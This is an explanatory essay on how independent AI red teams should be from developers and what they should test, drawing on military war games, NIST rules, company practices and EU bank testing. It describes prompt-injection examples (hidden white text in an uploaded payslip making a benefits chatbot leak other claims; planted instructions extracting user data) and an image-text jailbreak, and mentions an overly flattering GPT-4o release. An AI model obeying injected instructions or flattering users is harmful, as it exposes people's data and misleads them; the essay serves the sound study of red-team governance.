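# The independence and scope of AI red teams

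## Red, blue and purple teams and the rules they work under

A red team is a group of people, sometimes aided by software, who attack a system so that its owner learns of its faults before an enemy, a criminal or an unlucky user does. The system can be a war plan, a bank's computer network or an AI model. Testers attack a chatbot mostly by talking to it. They type prompts (the texts that a user enters) to try to draw out something the developers meant to prevent, such as instructions for a weapon or another customer's data. They reword requests that fail and follow up on those that partly succeed.

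People who run or commission AI red teams disagree about how independent the team should be from the people who built the system. They also disagree about its mandate, meaning the harms and system parts it has to examine. Some would confine it to technical failures, while others would add harm to groups, institutions and public life.

### How red teaming differs from other tests

A benchmark test is a fixed list of prompts, sometimes thousands, that evaluators give to every model in the same form and usually score by machine. According to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, a red team's attacks differ from model to model, which makes it hard to rank models by the results. But the testers can follow up a weakness as soon as they find it and update their wording as, for example, self-harm communities change their slang.

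In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a particular system or component within agreed limits of time, resources and skill. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a red team exercise as broader in its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards for federal agencies. The red team imitates an adversary who wants to disrupt the organisation's work, and it may deceive staff by email or telephone as well as attack software. The exercise therefore also tests how well the organisation can defend itself.

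An auditor checks a system or an organisation against a preset standard. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats Wood and Duggan's warning that people who mistake a red team for an audit may share less about possible weaknesses. A red team also cannot certify that a system is safe. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) points out that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. However, people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise.

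### Who takes part

The blue team protects the system and repairs it. In AI companies, its members are often the developers. NIST's glossary entry for *blue team* describes them as defending over a significant period, in realistic conditions, and under rules that a neutral group helps to set and monitor. That group is the white team, which the European rules for testing banks call the control team. It consists of the few people who know about an exercise, set its limits and can stop it. According to NIST's *White Team* entry, they also act as judges, keep score and resolve disputes. They have to be careful about what they tell the other teams. For a 2016 exercise in which teams from several schools defended networks, NSA's *CDX White Cell Rules of Engagement* (2016) forbade the controllers to tell one blue team what the attackers had exploited against another.

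In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work through attacks together and share what they know. Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar, in *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, count it among the newer approaches in computer security.

Testers also differ in whom they work for. In-house (first-party) testers are the developer's own staff. Contracted (second-party) testers are outsiders the developer hires. Independent (third-party) testers do not work for the developer. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works within the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

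### From war games to chatbots

The colours come from the military. Pendleton and colleagues trace them to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian tabletop game that they date to 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, kept the scheme in Cold War simulations that it ran for the US government, with red as the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA) brought the practice to computers, with independent evaluators who played the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired similar groups, called "tiger teams". After the attacks of September 2001 the CIA created a "Red Cell", and an army school at Fort Leavenworth began to teach officers to challenge their own side's assumptions.

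AI companies took the term "red teaming" from computer security and use it more loosely. CSET wrote in 2023 that a security red team breaks into something, whereas much AI red teaming consists of coaxing a model with prompts, which some experts consider closer to stress testing. At the DEF CON hacker conference that August, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. Their challenges included getting a model to state a wrong answer to a maths problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. Later that year, the US president's executive order on AI defined red teaming even more broadly, as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and included discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws.

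Feffer and colleagues object that such a definition leaves open which risks a team should look for, who should be on it, what resources it should have and what should happen to its findings. They compared six exercises, on systems such as Bing Chat, GPT-4 and Claude, and found that the organisers differed on nearly all of these points. They argue that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about model safety "verges on security theater". They relied, as they acknowledge, on what companies chose to disclose, so actual practice may be better than it looks. Still, people learn little from hearing that a company red-teamed its model unless the company also publishes the terms of the exercise.

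### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge, a war game that the US Joint Forces Command held in the summer of 2002, showed how much those terms matter. Congress had ordered the exercise, which cost $250 million and involved some 13,500 service members. Planners wanted to test new concepts of fast, information-led warfare in an imagined conflict of 2007. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reconstructed the game from interviews with most of the senior officials. A blue team of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell played the United States. A red team of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played a state resembling Iraq or Iran. A white cell ran the game.

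Van Riper had reason to be wary. In an exercise the year before, the controllers had told him that blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although blue's commander never knew where they were. This time the command promised him free play, and its head, General Buck Kernan, said publicly that red could win.

Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. His forces fired missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives made suicide attacks on the fleet. The barrage overwhelmed the ships' defences, and within five or ten minutes red had sunk 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

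Kernan told the white cell to refloat the fleet. Real paratroopers and Marines were waiting to practise a forced landing within a 36-hour window, and the landing made no sense without ships. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper wrote that the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, and based the figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". He acknowledged that the computer model had been unfair to blue, whose missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from the air. But when a retired naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, blue regained only one cruiser.

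The controllers then placed more restrictions on red. They changed the rules for night fighting on 28 July and again on 29 July, after which blue's ground forces but not red's could start a fight in the dark. They forbade red to shoot at blue's transport aircraft, told it to leave its air defences in the open and refused its requests to use chemical weapons. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. A week later, when blue lacked the strength to take four islands, the controllers had red script a surrender on two of them.

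Van Riper judged each constraint by its effect on the assessment, and he considered the shifting night rules minor. His main complaint was that after 29 July blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy who "could win", and that blue's later successes were therefore not evidence for the new concepts. Pentagon officials nevertheless announced that the exercise had validated all 11 concepts. Joint Forces Command conceded in its final report, which was not made public for years, that the controllers had constrained red until "the end state was scripted".

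Zenko is more forgiving than most who retell the story. He notes that Van Riper was a prominent sceptic of the concepts and set out to show their shortcomings. In an interview with Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Zenko added that a command running such a large exercise would refloat ships if it had to. That is a fair defence of the reset, since the troops needed their landing, but it does not support the claim of validation, because by then the controllers had removed any chance that the concepts would fail. Bell, who lost the fleet, thought the red team had done exactly its job and later had at least 20 red teams set up. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior officers and heard nothing back. The Pentagon released part of the report eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it. Teachers of wargaming,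 including the two who wrote War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, use the game as an example of how not to run one.

### What rules of engagement settle

Rules of engagement are the written terms of an exercise. According to NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* glossary entry, the parties set them before a test starts, and they give the testers authority to act without asking for further permission. The rules authorise testers as much as they limit them, and Van Riper lost that authority when the controllers rewrote the rules mid-game.

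The rules first list what the red team may attack. NSA's *CDX Red Cell Rules of Engagement* (2016), written for that year's exercise for schools, put the scoring software off limits. If the defenders had failed to install that software on a machine, the red team could destroy the machine completely, but only after a white cell representative agreed. For an AI system, the parties have to name the version of the model and say whether the testers will attack it alone or inside the product that people use. Most exercises cover only the model, according to CSET, though many of the harms that worry policymakers arise in the larger system around it.

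A red team may be allowed only to type prompts, or also to use stolen passwords, tamper with training data and make deceptive calls to staff. It may be given an ordinary chat window, a copy of the model without its safeguards, or access to the model's internal parameters. The law also sets some limits that no contract can lift. Making child sexual abuse material is a crime in Britain, so Ofcom notes that firms cannot directly test whether a model will produce it.

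The length of an exercise affects what testers find. In some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, testers with little time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to provoke, and harder areas may have gone untested. Stopping conditions specify who can halt the work and which events require them to, such as an attack beginning to damage a live service. The parties also need a plan for handling any real personal data the testers uncover, and NIST suggests putting that plan in the rules or a contract.

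The last rules, on reporting, set who receives the findings, how soon, and who has to act on them. In three of the six cases, the organisers published no examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. A contract may also give the company a redaction right, the power to remove material from a tester's published report. Researchers without a contract depend on a safe harbour, the company's promise not to sue or ban them for testing in good faith. Ofcom advises firms to keep the option of cancelling a launch if the faults are bad enough.

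### What NIST means by independent

NIST's control on penetration testing, CA-8, has an enhancement, CA-8(1), that calls for an independent agent or team. NIST explains independence as impartiality, meaning that the testers must be "free from perceived or actual conflicts of interest" over the development, operation or management of the system they attack. CA-8 allows both internal and external testing, so a company's own security group could qualify if its members neither built the system nor run it. A hired firm that hopes for another contract might not qualify, since a perceived conflict is enough to rule it out.

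NIST is stricter about the assessors who continuously monitor a system's safeguards. Under CA-7(1), they may not assess their own work or act as managers or employees of the organisation they serve. The members of an in-house red team are employees, so the team could not meet this standard even if it had separate offices. A company that calls its red team independent may mean either standard, or simply that the team comes from outside.

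### One chatbot, two mandates

A hypothetical case shows what difference a red team's mandate makes. A city's benefits agency buys a chatbot that tells residents whether they qualify for help with rent and lets them upload documents for a claim. Before launch, the agency commissions a red team.

A team working under narrow rules looks for prompt injection and data leaks. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its operator. For example, a tester might upload a payslip with white text on the white page telling the chatbot to list the last five claims it handled. If the chatbot reveals a stranger's name and rent, that single transcript proves the flaw, and the developers can fix it and test the same payslip again.

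Under a broad set of rules, the team does all this and also tests whether the chatbot wrongly turns some groups away more often than others. The testers write 200 pairs of enquiries from people who do qualify. The two enquiries in each pair contain the same facts, but one is in fluent English and the other in the English of a recent immigrant. Suppose the chatbot wrongly turns away 8 of the 200 fluent writers (4 per cent) and 30 of the 200 others (15 per cent). The harm lies in the difference between these rates, which no single reply reveals because the chatbot makes the same mistake with some fluent writers. Harm to groups, institutions or public life is called societal harm, and it may not be visible in any single output.

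The broad rules also cover the agency's caseworkers. They might come to rely on the chatbot's summaries and stop reading the files, or people the chatbot turned away might appeal weeks later. To find out, the team needs interviews and appeal figures from before and after the launch, which it can't get by prompting the chatbot. Some of these effects could occur even if the chatbot never made a mistake, for example if the agency dismissed the staff who used to handle difficult cases. That would be structural harm, which is societal harm that arises from how a system changes incentives, power or markets, without an attacker or a malfunction.

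A team under the narrow rules could truthfully report two leaks, both repaired, while the immigrant kept getting the wrong answer. The result would be the same whether the testers came from the developer or from elsewhere.

| | Narrow mandate: prompt injection and data leaks | Broad mandate: also wrong refusals by group and effects on caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers from the developer's staff** | The developer's security engineers attack the chatbot | The developer's staff, among them a social researcher, also run the paired enquiries and interview caseworkers |
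| **Testers from outside** | A security firm with no stake in the chatbot attacks it | A university group and a tenants' advice charity join the security firm, run the paired enquiries and interview caseworkers |

The table's rows show who does the testing, and its columns show what they look for. An agency can change one without changing the other. At DEF CON, for example, the organisers brought in thousands of outsiders to work through challenges that others had chosen. Each change also has a drawback. The developer's staff can read the chatbot's logs whenever they like, but under the broad mandate they would be asking whether their employer should have sold the product at all. The university group could ask that freely if the agency let it see the appeal figures.

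## The case for a separate attack team inside the company

A company can employ its own attackers and still keep them apart from the people who build and sell its products. Supporters of this arrangement want the attackers to have an employee's access and some of an outsider's freedom.

Employees can attack a model while it is still in training, when the developers can change it most easily. They know which databases a product reads and whom to ask about an odd result. The company can also trust them with findings it would hesitate to show anyone else, such as an attack that still works on a live service. When Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, an internal research group, it argued that the group has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Even Feffer and colleagues, who warned of security theater, accept that companies may use red teaming effectively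 in private.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for catastrophic risks, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, whatever the plans for release. Someone therefore has to measure that ability before the model is finished, and a tester who first sees the model in the week of its launch is too late to protect anyone during development. OpenAI placed a model at this level for the first time in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

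The argument for a separate reporting line is that every serious finding threatens the launch date a product manager has promised. If that manager also writes the red team's performance reviews, its members have a reason to test gently or to call a serious fault minor. They have much less to lose from a delay if they report to an executive with no product to launch.

### What separation consists of

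Making a red team a separate unit on the organisation chart does little to guarantee its independence. Van Riper commanded the red team in the Millennium Challenge exercise and had his own staff, but the exercise director still bypassed him when giving orders. A team's independence depends on several powers, and a company can grant some of them without the others.

Whoever hires and promotes the attackers has the steadiest influence over them, because that influence works without anyone giving an order. Who chooses the targets matters almost as much. Developers who choose the targets may leave out a component that worries them, or one they never considered a risk. A product head who can stop a test for any reason can stop it just as it starts to produce results. This is harder to do when a control team from outside the product group applies written stopping conditions.

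If the product's managers edit the red team's report before senior executives read it, they can describe a critical fault as moderate. Sending an unedited copy to someone above those managers prevents this.

The greatest power a red team can have is to delay a release. A company can give that power to the red team, to a committee that hears the team's findings, or to nobody below the chief executive. If the red team had it, developers would have more reason to hide problems from the team. NIST's test for whether penetration testers are independent concerns conflicts of interest, so a team could pass it without having any say over releases.

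### Microsoft: attackers who do not repair

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team first looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products. The work grew quickly. DIGIT, drawing on a Microsoft transparency report, counts 67 operations in 2024 alone. The team's founder wrote in SC Media that it had tested every flagship Copilot, Microsoft's line of AI assistants, probably before customers got them.

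The testers start from a possible harm and work backwards to ways of causing it. They describe each attack by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In a prompt injection against an assistant that summarises email, for example, the actor might be a scammer. The weakness is that the assistant can't reliably tell instructions from the text it is reading, and the impact could be stolen data or a malware infection.

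The person a red team imitates need not be hostile. In one operation, the testers played users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one. In another, they gave an image generator prompts that didn't state anyone's gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the team, told Microsoft's news site that security and responsible AI are "different facets of the same coin" and that one team should look at both.

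As the number of products grew, the team could no longer test everything by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations of a prompt, sends them to a model and scores the replies. The tool scores hate speech well enough, but the team still relies on human experts to assess replies about medicine or weapons.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, which usually require full access to the model. One model that accepted text and images usually refused a dangerous request typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote it across a picture. In a longer attack, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the product write a script that called those functions and extracted private user data.

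These results weaken one part of the case for insiders. The picture trick needed no inside knowledge, and the testers found the internal functions by probing, much as an outsider would. Their employment mainly gave them the chance to attack early and permission to carry the attack through to the end.

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks. Product teams develop the repairs, other teams run the standard safety benchmarks, and the company's Office of Responsible AI helps define which content counts as harmful. For example, the red team found that a video-processing service used an outdated component that could let a malicious file reach Microsoft's internal resources. The team behind the service then updated the component and cut it off from the network. This division means the red team never has to judge its own repairs, but it also depends on other teams to act on its findings.

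Microsoft has described the team as "independent of Microsoft product-building teams", in a statement quoted in Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*. The statement also makes the team responsible for measuring and managing harm, a wider role than the one in the 2025 paper. In 2023 Microsoft promised independent red teaming of all high-risk AI systems before deployment. A Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft had set up with OpenAI in 2021 reviewed the most advanced models before release, including GPT-4.

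Bullwinkel and colleagues establish that the attackers and the builders at Microsoft are different people, but they don't say who the attack team's leader reports to, who decides promotions or whether the team can delay a product. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper how well Microsoft protects the attackers when the two groups disagree.

### Google: attackers within the security organisation

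Google also separates attackers from builders, but it gives the builders more of the testing. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) reserves the term "red teaming" for exercises in which the team plays an attacker with a specific goal against a whole system. A product's engineers are supposed to do what Google calls adversarial testing, such as searching for single prompts that produce bad results. The AI Red Team's exercises supplement those tests.

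Google's AI Red Team works closely with the company's older security red team. Some attacks on a model require access to internal systems, such as those that train it, so the older team may break in first and let the AI specialists continue from there. A separate group in Trust and Safety looks for abusive content, and Google Research has had a team that builds tools for finding ethical risks. The AI Red Team can therefore keep a fairly narrow mandate without leaving those subjects uncovered.

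*How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes attackers who have considerable freedom over targets but strict limits on method. They decide whom to imitate and what that person's abilities and goals are. They may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. They may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone. They may never touch real customer data, even after finding a way to reach it, so they create artificial accounts to attack instead.

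The red team also logs everything it does. The log protects the team if someone questions its conduct, and lets the defenders tell an exercise from a real break-in. Afterwards, both sides use it to see which actions the defenders noticed and which they missed.

The team writes up its results as "attack narratives" and shares them with the relevant teams. Fabian and Rosenblatt want the narratives to guide defences, research and spending on security. They don't mention any executive who has to respond, or any power for the team to hold back a launch, so its influence seems to depend on persuasion.

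### OpenAI: safety under research

OpenAI reorganized its in-house testers in the summer of 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. The chief research officer told staff that safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of VP of Research and Safety. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) relies on a Wired report and counts this as the second such merger in less than two years.

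In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Nobody disputes that different people are now responsible for different risks, but there is disagreement about whether the team still exists. In the original article, Constantin objected that no single team assessed all the risks together any longer.

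These leaders may not be tied to any product's launch date, but the executive above them is also responsible for research, and researchers make the models more capable. A red team can therefore sit outside the product group and still report through the group that builds the model. This arrangement also helps findings directly reach the people who can change the training.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), its staff use fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Other people decide whether to release a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has kept alongside its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Testers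 who find a problem therefore depend on others to act on it, and they may not. In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o although some testers had said that it felt slightly off.

### Anthropic: attackers beside economists

In March 2026 Anthropic placed its Frontier Red Team in the new Anthropic Institute, together with the Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit. It started with around 30 people from the three teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

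Of the four companies' arrangements, this one puts the red team furthest from the product on paper, because its chief is responsible for public benefit and has no product to launch, though he is still a company executive. At that distance, the team may also end up writing papers that nobody building the next model has to read. Anthropic's answer, in the institute's May 2026 research agenda, is that the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes" (Anthropic, 2026). The company also expects the institute's work to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body charged with keeping Anthropic's actions in humanity's long-term interest, so the red team's findings could reach people above the company's managers. But in the agenda, Anthropic neither promises that the Trust will see the team's reports unedited nor gives the team the power to delay a release.

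The move also gave the team more subjects to study. The agenda's questions on threats, many of which Anthropic intended for the red team, include whether AI favours attackers over defenders, how markets might put a price on AI risks, and whether AI makes surveillance cheaper. Another is whether a crisis involving AI would call for something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Testers cannot answer these questions by prompting a model, and several concern structural harm. Anthropic placed the red team alongside economists and social scientists who know how to study them.

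The team's public work has stayed closer to security. In July 2026 its leader, Logan Graham, called for industry-wide safety standards and warned about models that can hack (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). By November, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page listed the team's fields as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, and its recent projects included a service that finds flaws in open-source software. In July 2026 the team also published bad news about its own employer in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

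Some of Anthropic's testing happens outside the institute. The Alignment team, which was not among the three that moved, develops methods for training Claude, the company's model, and also tests whether Claude stays honest and harmless, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page. The separation between Anthropic's red team and its products therefore does not extend to every test the company runs.

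### The same employer

However a company is organized, its attackers and builders work for the same employer. Attackers who own shares in the company may lose money if a finding delays an important model. They may also later report to the executive whose launch they delayed. NIST's stricter standard, which applies to assessors who monitor safeguards, therefore excludes all employees.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made the objection more pressing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had grown to more than 5,000 employees and was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision. *Why I left Anthropic's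 safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition leads every leading AI company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. If so, a new reporting line can't solve the problem, since the executive at the top faces the same competition. But neither Nolan nor Benton describes a red teamer who softened a finding to protect a career. Their accounts are evidence about the pressures on red teamers, which a well-protected team might withstand.

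Defenders of in-house teams reply that outsiders arrive late and see less. They can also cite Anthropic's work in 2026. In February the company aimed to match its bug bounty, a programme in which hundreds of outsiders earn rewards for getting past its safeguards. The goal covered the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic built an automated attack system and compared it with bounties on the biological filters between April and September. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it declared the goal met in October. So a company may no longer need large numbers of outsiders to find many of its jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. But Anthropic both set this test and judged the result, an arrangement of the kind that critics of in-house testing object to.

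Outsiders can also start early. Before the release of GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers access to successive versions of the model over several months, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a further step in November 2026, when OpenAI began placing assessors from four outside organisations within the company. Because the developer decides when outsiders come in and how much they see, their late arrival is a good reason for a company to have its own attackers, but not to rely on them alone.

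## The case for attackers and developers working together

Supporters of closer cooperation point out that an in-house red team, even one with its own reporting line, can write reports that nobody acts on. Finding a fault does not make users safer until the developers repair it, and may make them less safe in the meantime, because someone could steal the written description. Supporters therefore argue that attackers should stay and help until the repair holds.

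Attackers also know things that their reports leave out. Suppose the red team for the benefits agency's chatbot reports the payslip with white text on a white page, and the developers respond by stripping out white text. An attacker sitting next to them could immediately tell them that pale grey text and text one pixel high also work. If the two sides communicated only through reports, the developers might need two more rounds of testing to learn this.

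Surprise reports also cause resentment. Developers who learn of a fault at the same time as their superiors have a reason to dispute it and to be less helpful next time. They would have less to dispute if they had watched the attack succeed.

Finally, AI products change quickly. A red team's report describes one version, and by the time it arrives the developers may have rewritten the model's instructions, connected a new database or retrained the model. Titus and Russell (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that even combined attack and defence can fall short when retraining and new data keep changing a system, and that a developer can never "shrink-wrap AI and forget about it". If a product changes every week, attackers and developers have to talk roughly every week too.

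### Violet teaming

Titus and Russell want to go further than purple teaming. They propose "violet teaming", a term they take from an article by Aviv Ovadya in Wired. The people who look for weaknesses would also help build the remedy, and both jobs would include asking whether the system benefits the public.

Titus and Russell's main example is a model that designs DNA or proteins. The usual safeguard checks a design after the model produces it. They would instead build the check into the model, so that it screens for signs of virulence or transmissibility while generating the sequence. The team would then compare this model with an unrestricted one. A good remedy would make dangerous designs less likely and leave the model just as useful for ordinary protein engineering.

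The proposal includes a social part because many risks appear only when people start using a system. A violet team might study how a laboratory organises its work, or how a whole population behaves. In the disputes over the independence and scope of red teams, violet teaming combines close work with developers and a broad mandate.

Titus and Russell do not describe a violet team at work. They also don't say when the attackers should stop attacking and start helping, or settle who decides when attackers and developers disagree about whether a remedy is good enough. Attackers who helped design the DNA screen would want it to succeed, so under NIST's test for conflicts of interest they should not attack it later. Titus and Russell partly allow for this, since they regard outside audits and review boards as indispensable.

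### How Europe tests its banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the computer systems of financial firms. Article 26 of the act, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires firms selected by regulators to undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) at least every three years. Regulators select firms largely by how much damage their failure would do to the financial system. Despite its name, TLPT is a full red team exercise in which testers imitate real criminals and attack the live systems behind the firm's critical functions.

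The detailed binding requirements are in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190, the European Commission's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025). The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a guide to carrying them out and has no legal force of its own.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit | What the defenders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank forms a control team, and its board approves the scope | 3 months for the plan and 6 for the scope, counted from the authority's notice | Nothing |
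| Threat intelligence | An outside firm proposes scenarios, and the control team's leader picks at least three | Usually about 4 weeks | Nothing |
| Attack | The red team attacks live systems | At least 12 weeks | Nothing, unless they detect it |
| Red team's report | The red team describes its attacks and the weaknesses it found | Within 4 weeks of the attack's end | That a test took place, and then the report |
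| Purple teaming | The defenders write their own report, and both sides replay the attack and explore further ones | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end | What the attackers did |
| Remediation plan | The bank sets out its repairs | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that it has assessed both reports | What the attackers did |

The control team needs members senior enough to make decisions about risk and well placed to hear if the defenders notice anything. Everyone involved refers to the test by a code name where possible. The authority appoints a test manager, who follows the work throughout but does not run it.

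The threat intelligence firm studies which criminals or states might attack this bank, and what they could learn about its staff and systems. It then writes scenarios that imitate different attackers. The bank chooses which scenarios to use, but at most one of them may rest on an imagined future threat. Because the firm writes the scenarios and the authority has to approve its intelligence report, it is harder for the bank to steer the attackers away from a weak spot.

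The red team then tries to reach "flags", which are agreed objectives inside the critical systems. It updates the control team and the test manager at least weekly. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that it doesn't spend the remaining weeks on one obstacle. Under the European Union's rules, the control team's leader and the test managers must both approve any change to the plan. In Millennium Challenge, by contrast, the controllers rewrote the rules during the game and didn't need outside consent.

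The defenders must not know about the attack, because staff who expect one are more alert than usual, and the bank would learn little about how they respond on an ordinary day. If the defenders notice something, the control team can tell them it is a routine penetration test. Sometimes that isn't enough, for example when the defenders have called the police or criminals have launched a real attack in the same week. The bank can then continue with limited purple teaming, in which both sides know about the test, but only as a last resort and with the authority's approval.

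The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes several ways for attackers and defenders to work together. In "catch-and-release", the defenders report each suspicious sign to the red team, which confirms whether its attack was the cause. If so, the defenders unlock the account or machine they had blocked, and the attack continues. In a war game, the defenders also know which flags the attackers are after. When an attack would be too dangerous to carry out on live systems, the two sides can build a proof of concept together, for example with dummy data.

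### What the two sides learn together

Once the attack is over, the control team's leader tells the defenders about it. The red team reports first, and the defenders then go through the attack step by step and list what they detected, with log entries as proof.

Comparing the attackers' and defenders' records shows things neither side could work out alone. An attacker who copied a file knows only that nobody stopped the copying. The bank's logs may have missed it, or recorded it without anyone noticing. An analyst may have dismissed an alarm, or the defenders may have responded ineffectively. Each failure needs a different repair, from better logging to better training. For the harder cases, the ECB suggests that the attackers repeat the steps on the live systems while the defenders describe what appears on their screens.

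The two sides also discuss scenarios they did not test. They might ask what the attackers could have done with more time, or how the bank would reopen after ransomware locked its files. Senior managers can join when the exercise is a discussion around a table.

The ECB acknowledges that defenders may find it hard to switch from defence to cooperation straight after an attack. It asks the red team to set an example by explaining its methods and acknowledging what the defenders did well. The European procedure also sets aside time to deal with any resentment the covert attack causes. The ECB bases its advice on experience from earlier tests, which is good evidence of what practitioners find useful but weaker evidence that purple teaming prevents break-ins.

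For each finding, the remediation plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair with its priority and expected completion date, the staff responsible, and the risk of doing nothing. The control team can have a critical weakness repaired during the attack, without waiting for the plan. Article 24 of DORA (European Union, 2022) also requires firms to have procedures for remedying every issue their tests reveal and for checking that they have fully dealt with each weakness.

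At the end, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the test followed the rules. The test has no pass or fail result, so even a bank with dozens of serious weaknesses can receive one. This removes one reason for a bank to want a gentle attack.

### Who may attack a bank

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2018), European authorities at first recognised a red-team test only if an outside firm carried it out. The ECB reasoned that a bank's internal team may have grown used to its systems and people, and that outside firms may have more resources and newer skills.

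DORA lets some firms use their own staff as testers. The European Union's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27* requires the authority to approve this, verify that the testers have sufficient resources and ensure that the firm avoids conflicts of interest during the design and the attack. The threat intelligence must still come from outside the firm. The delegated regulation also requires an internal team to have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm, or for a technology provider in the same group, for the previous 12 months. The ECB treats internal testing as an exception and excludes anyone who would help the defenders during an incident.

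A firm that uses internal testers must bring in external ones for every third test. If it tests only once every three years, nine years could pass between attacks by outsiders. A team that mixes staff and outsiders counts as internal, so a firm cannot meet the requirement by adding one consultant. The ECB still recommends adding at least an experienced outside manager to an internal team, for a fresh view.

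Banks that European regulators class as significant must always use external testers. The ECB, which supervises these banks directly, repeats the rule in its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*. Article 26, which sets the rule, gives no reason for it. The most likely reason is that the usual drawbacks of internal testers matter more at a bank whose failure could spread to others. Internal testers know what the bank's alarms can detect, so their attack is weaker evidence of how an outsider would fare. The ECB also sees a higher risk that internal testers will not be fully open about what they do.

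The bank still pays the external testers. The control team chooses and hires the firm, although it cannot sign the contract if the authority considers the firm unsuitable. These second-party testers may hope for another contract in three years.

### Applying the order to AI models

The European rules keep attackers and defenders apart during the attack, because contact would spoil the result, and bring them together afterwards. Even during the attack, the attackers speak to the bank's control team every week.

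While an AI model is in development, there are often no defenders watching the testers' chats for signs of an attack. The model also gives the same answers whether or not its developers know about the test, so a company would gain little by hiding the test from them.

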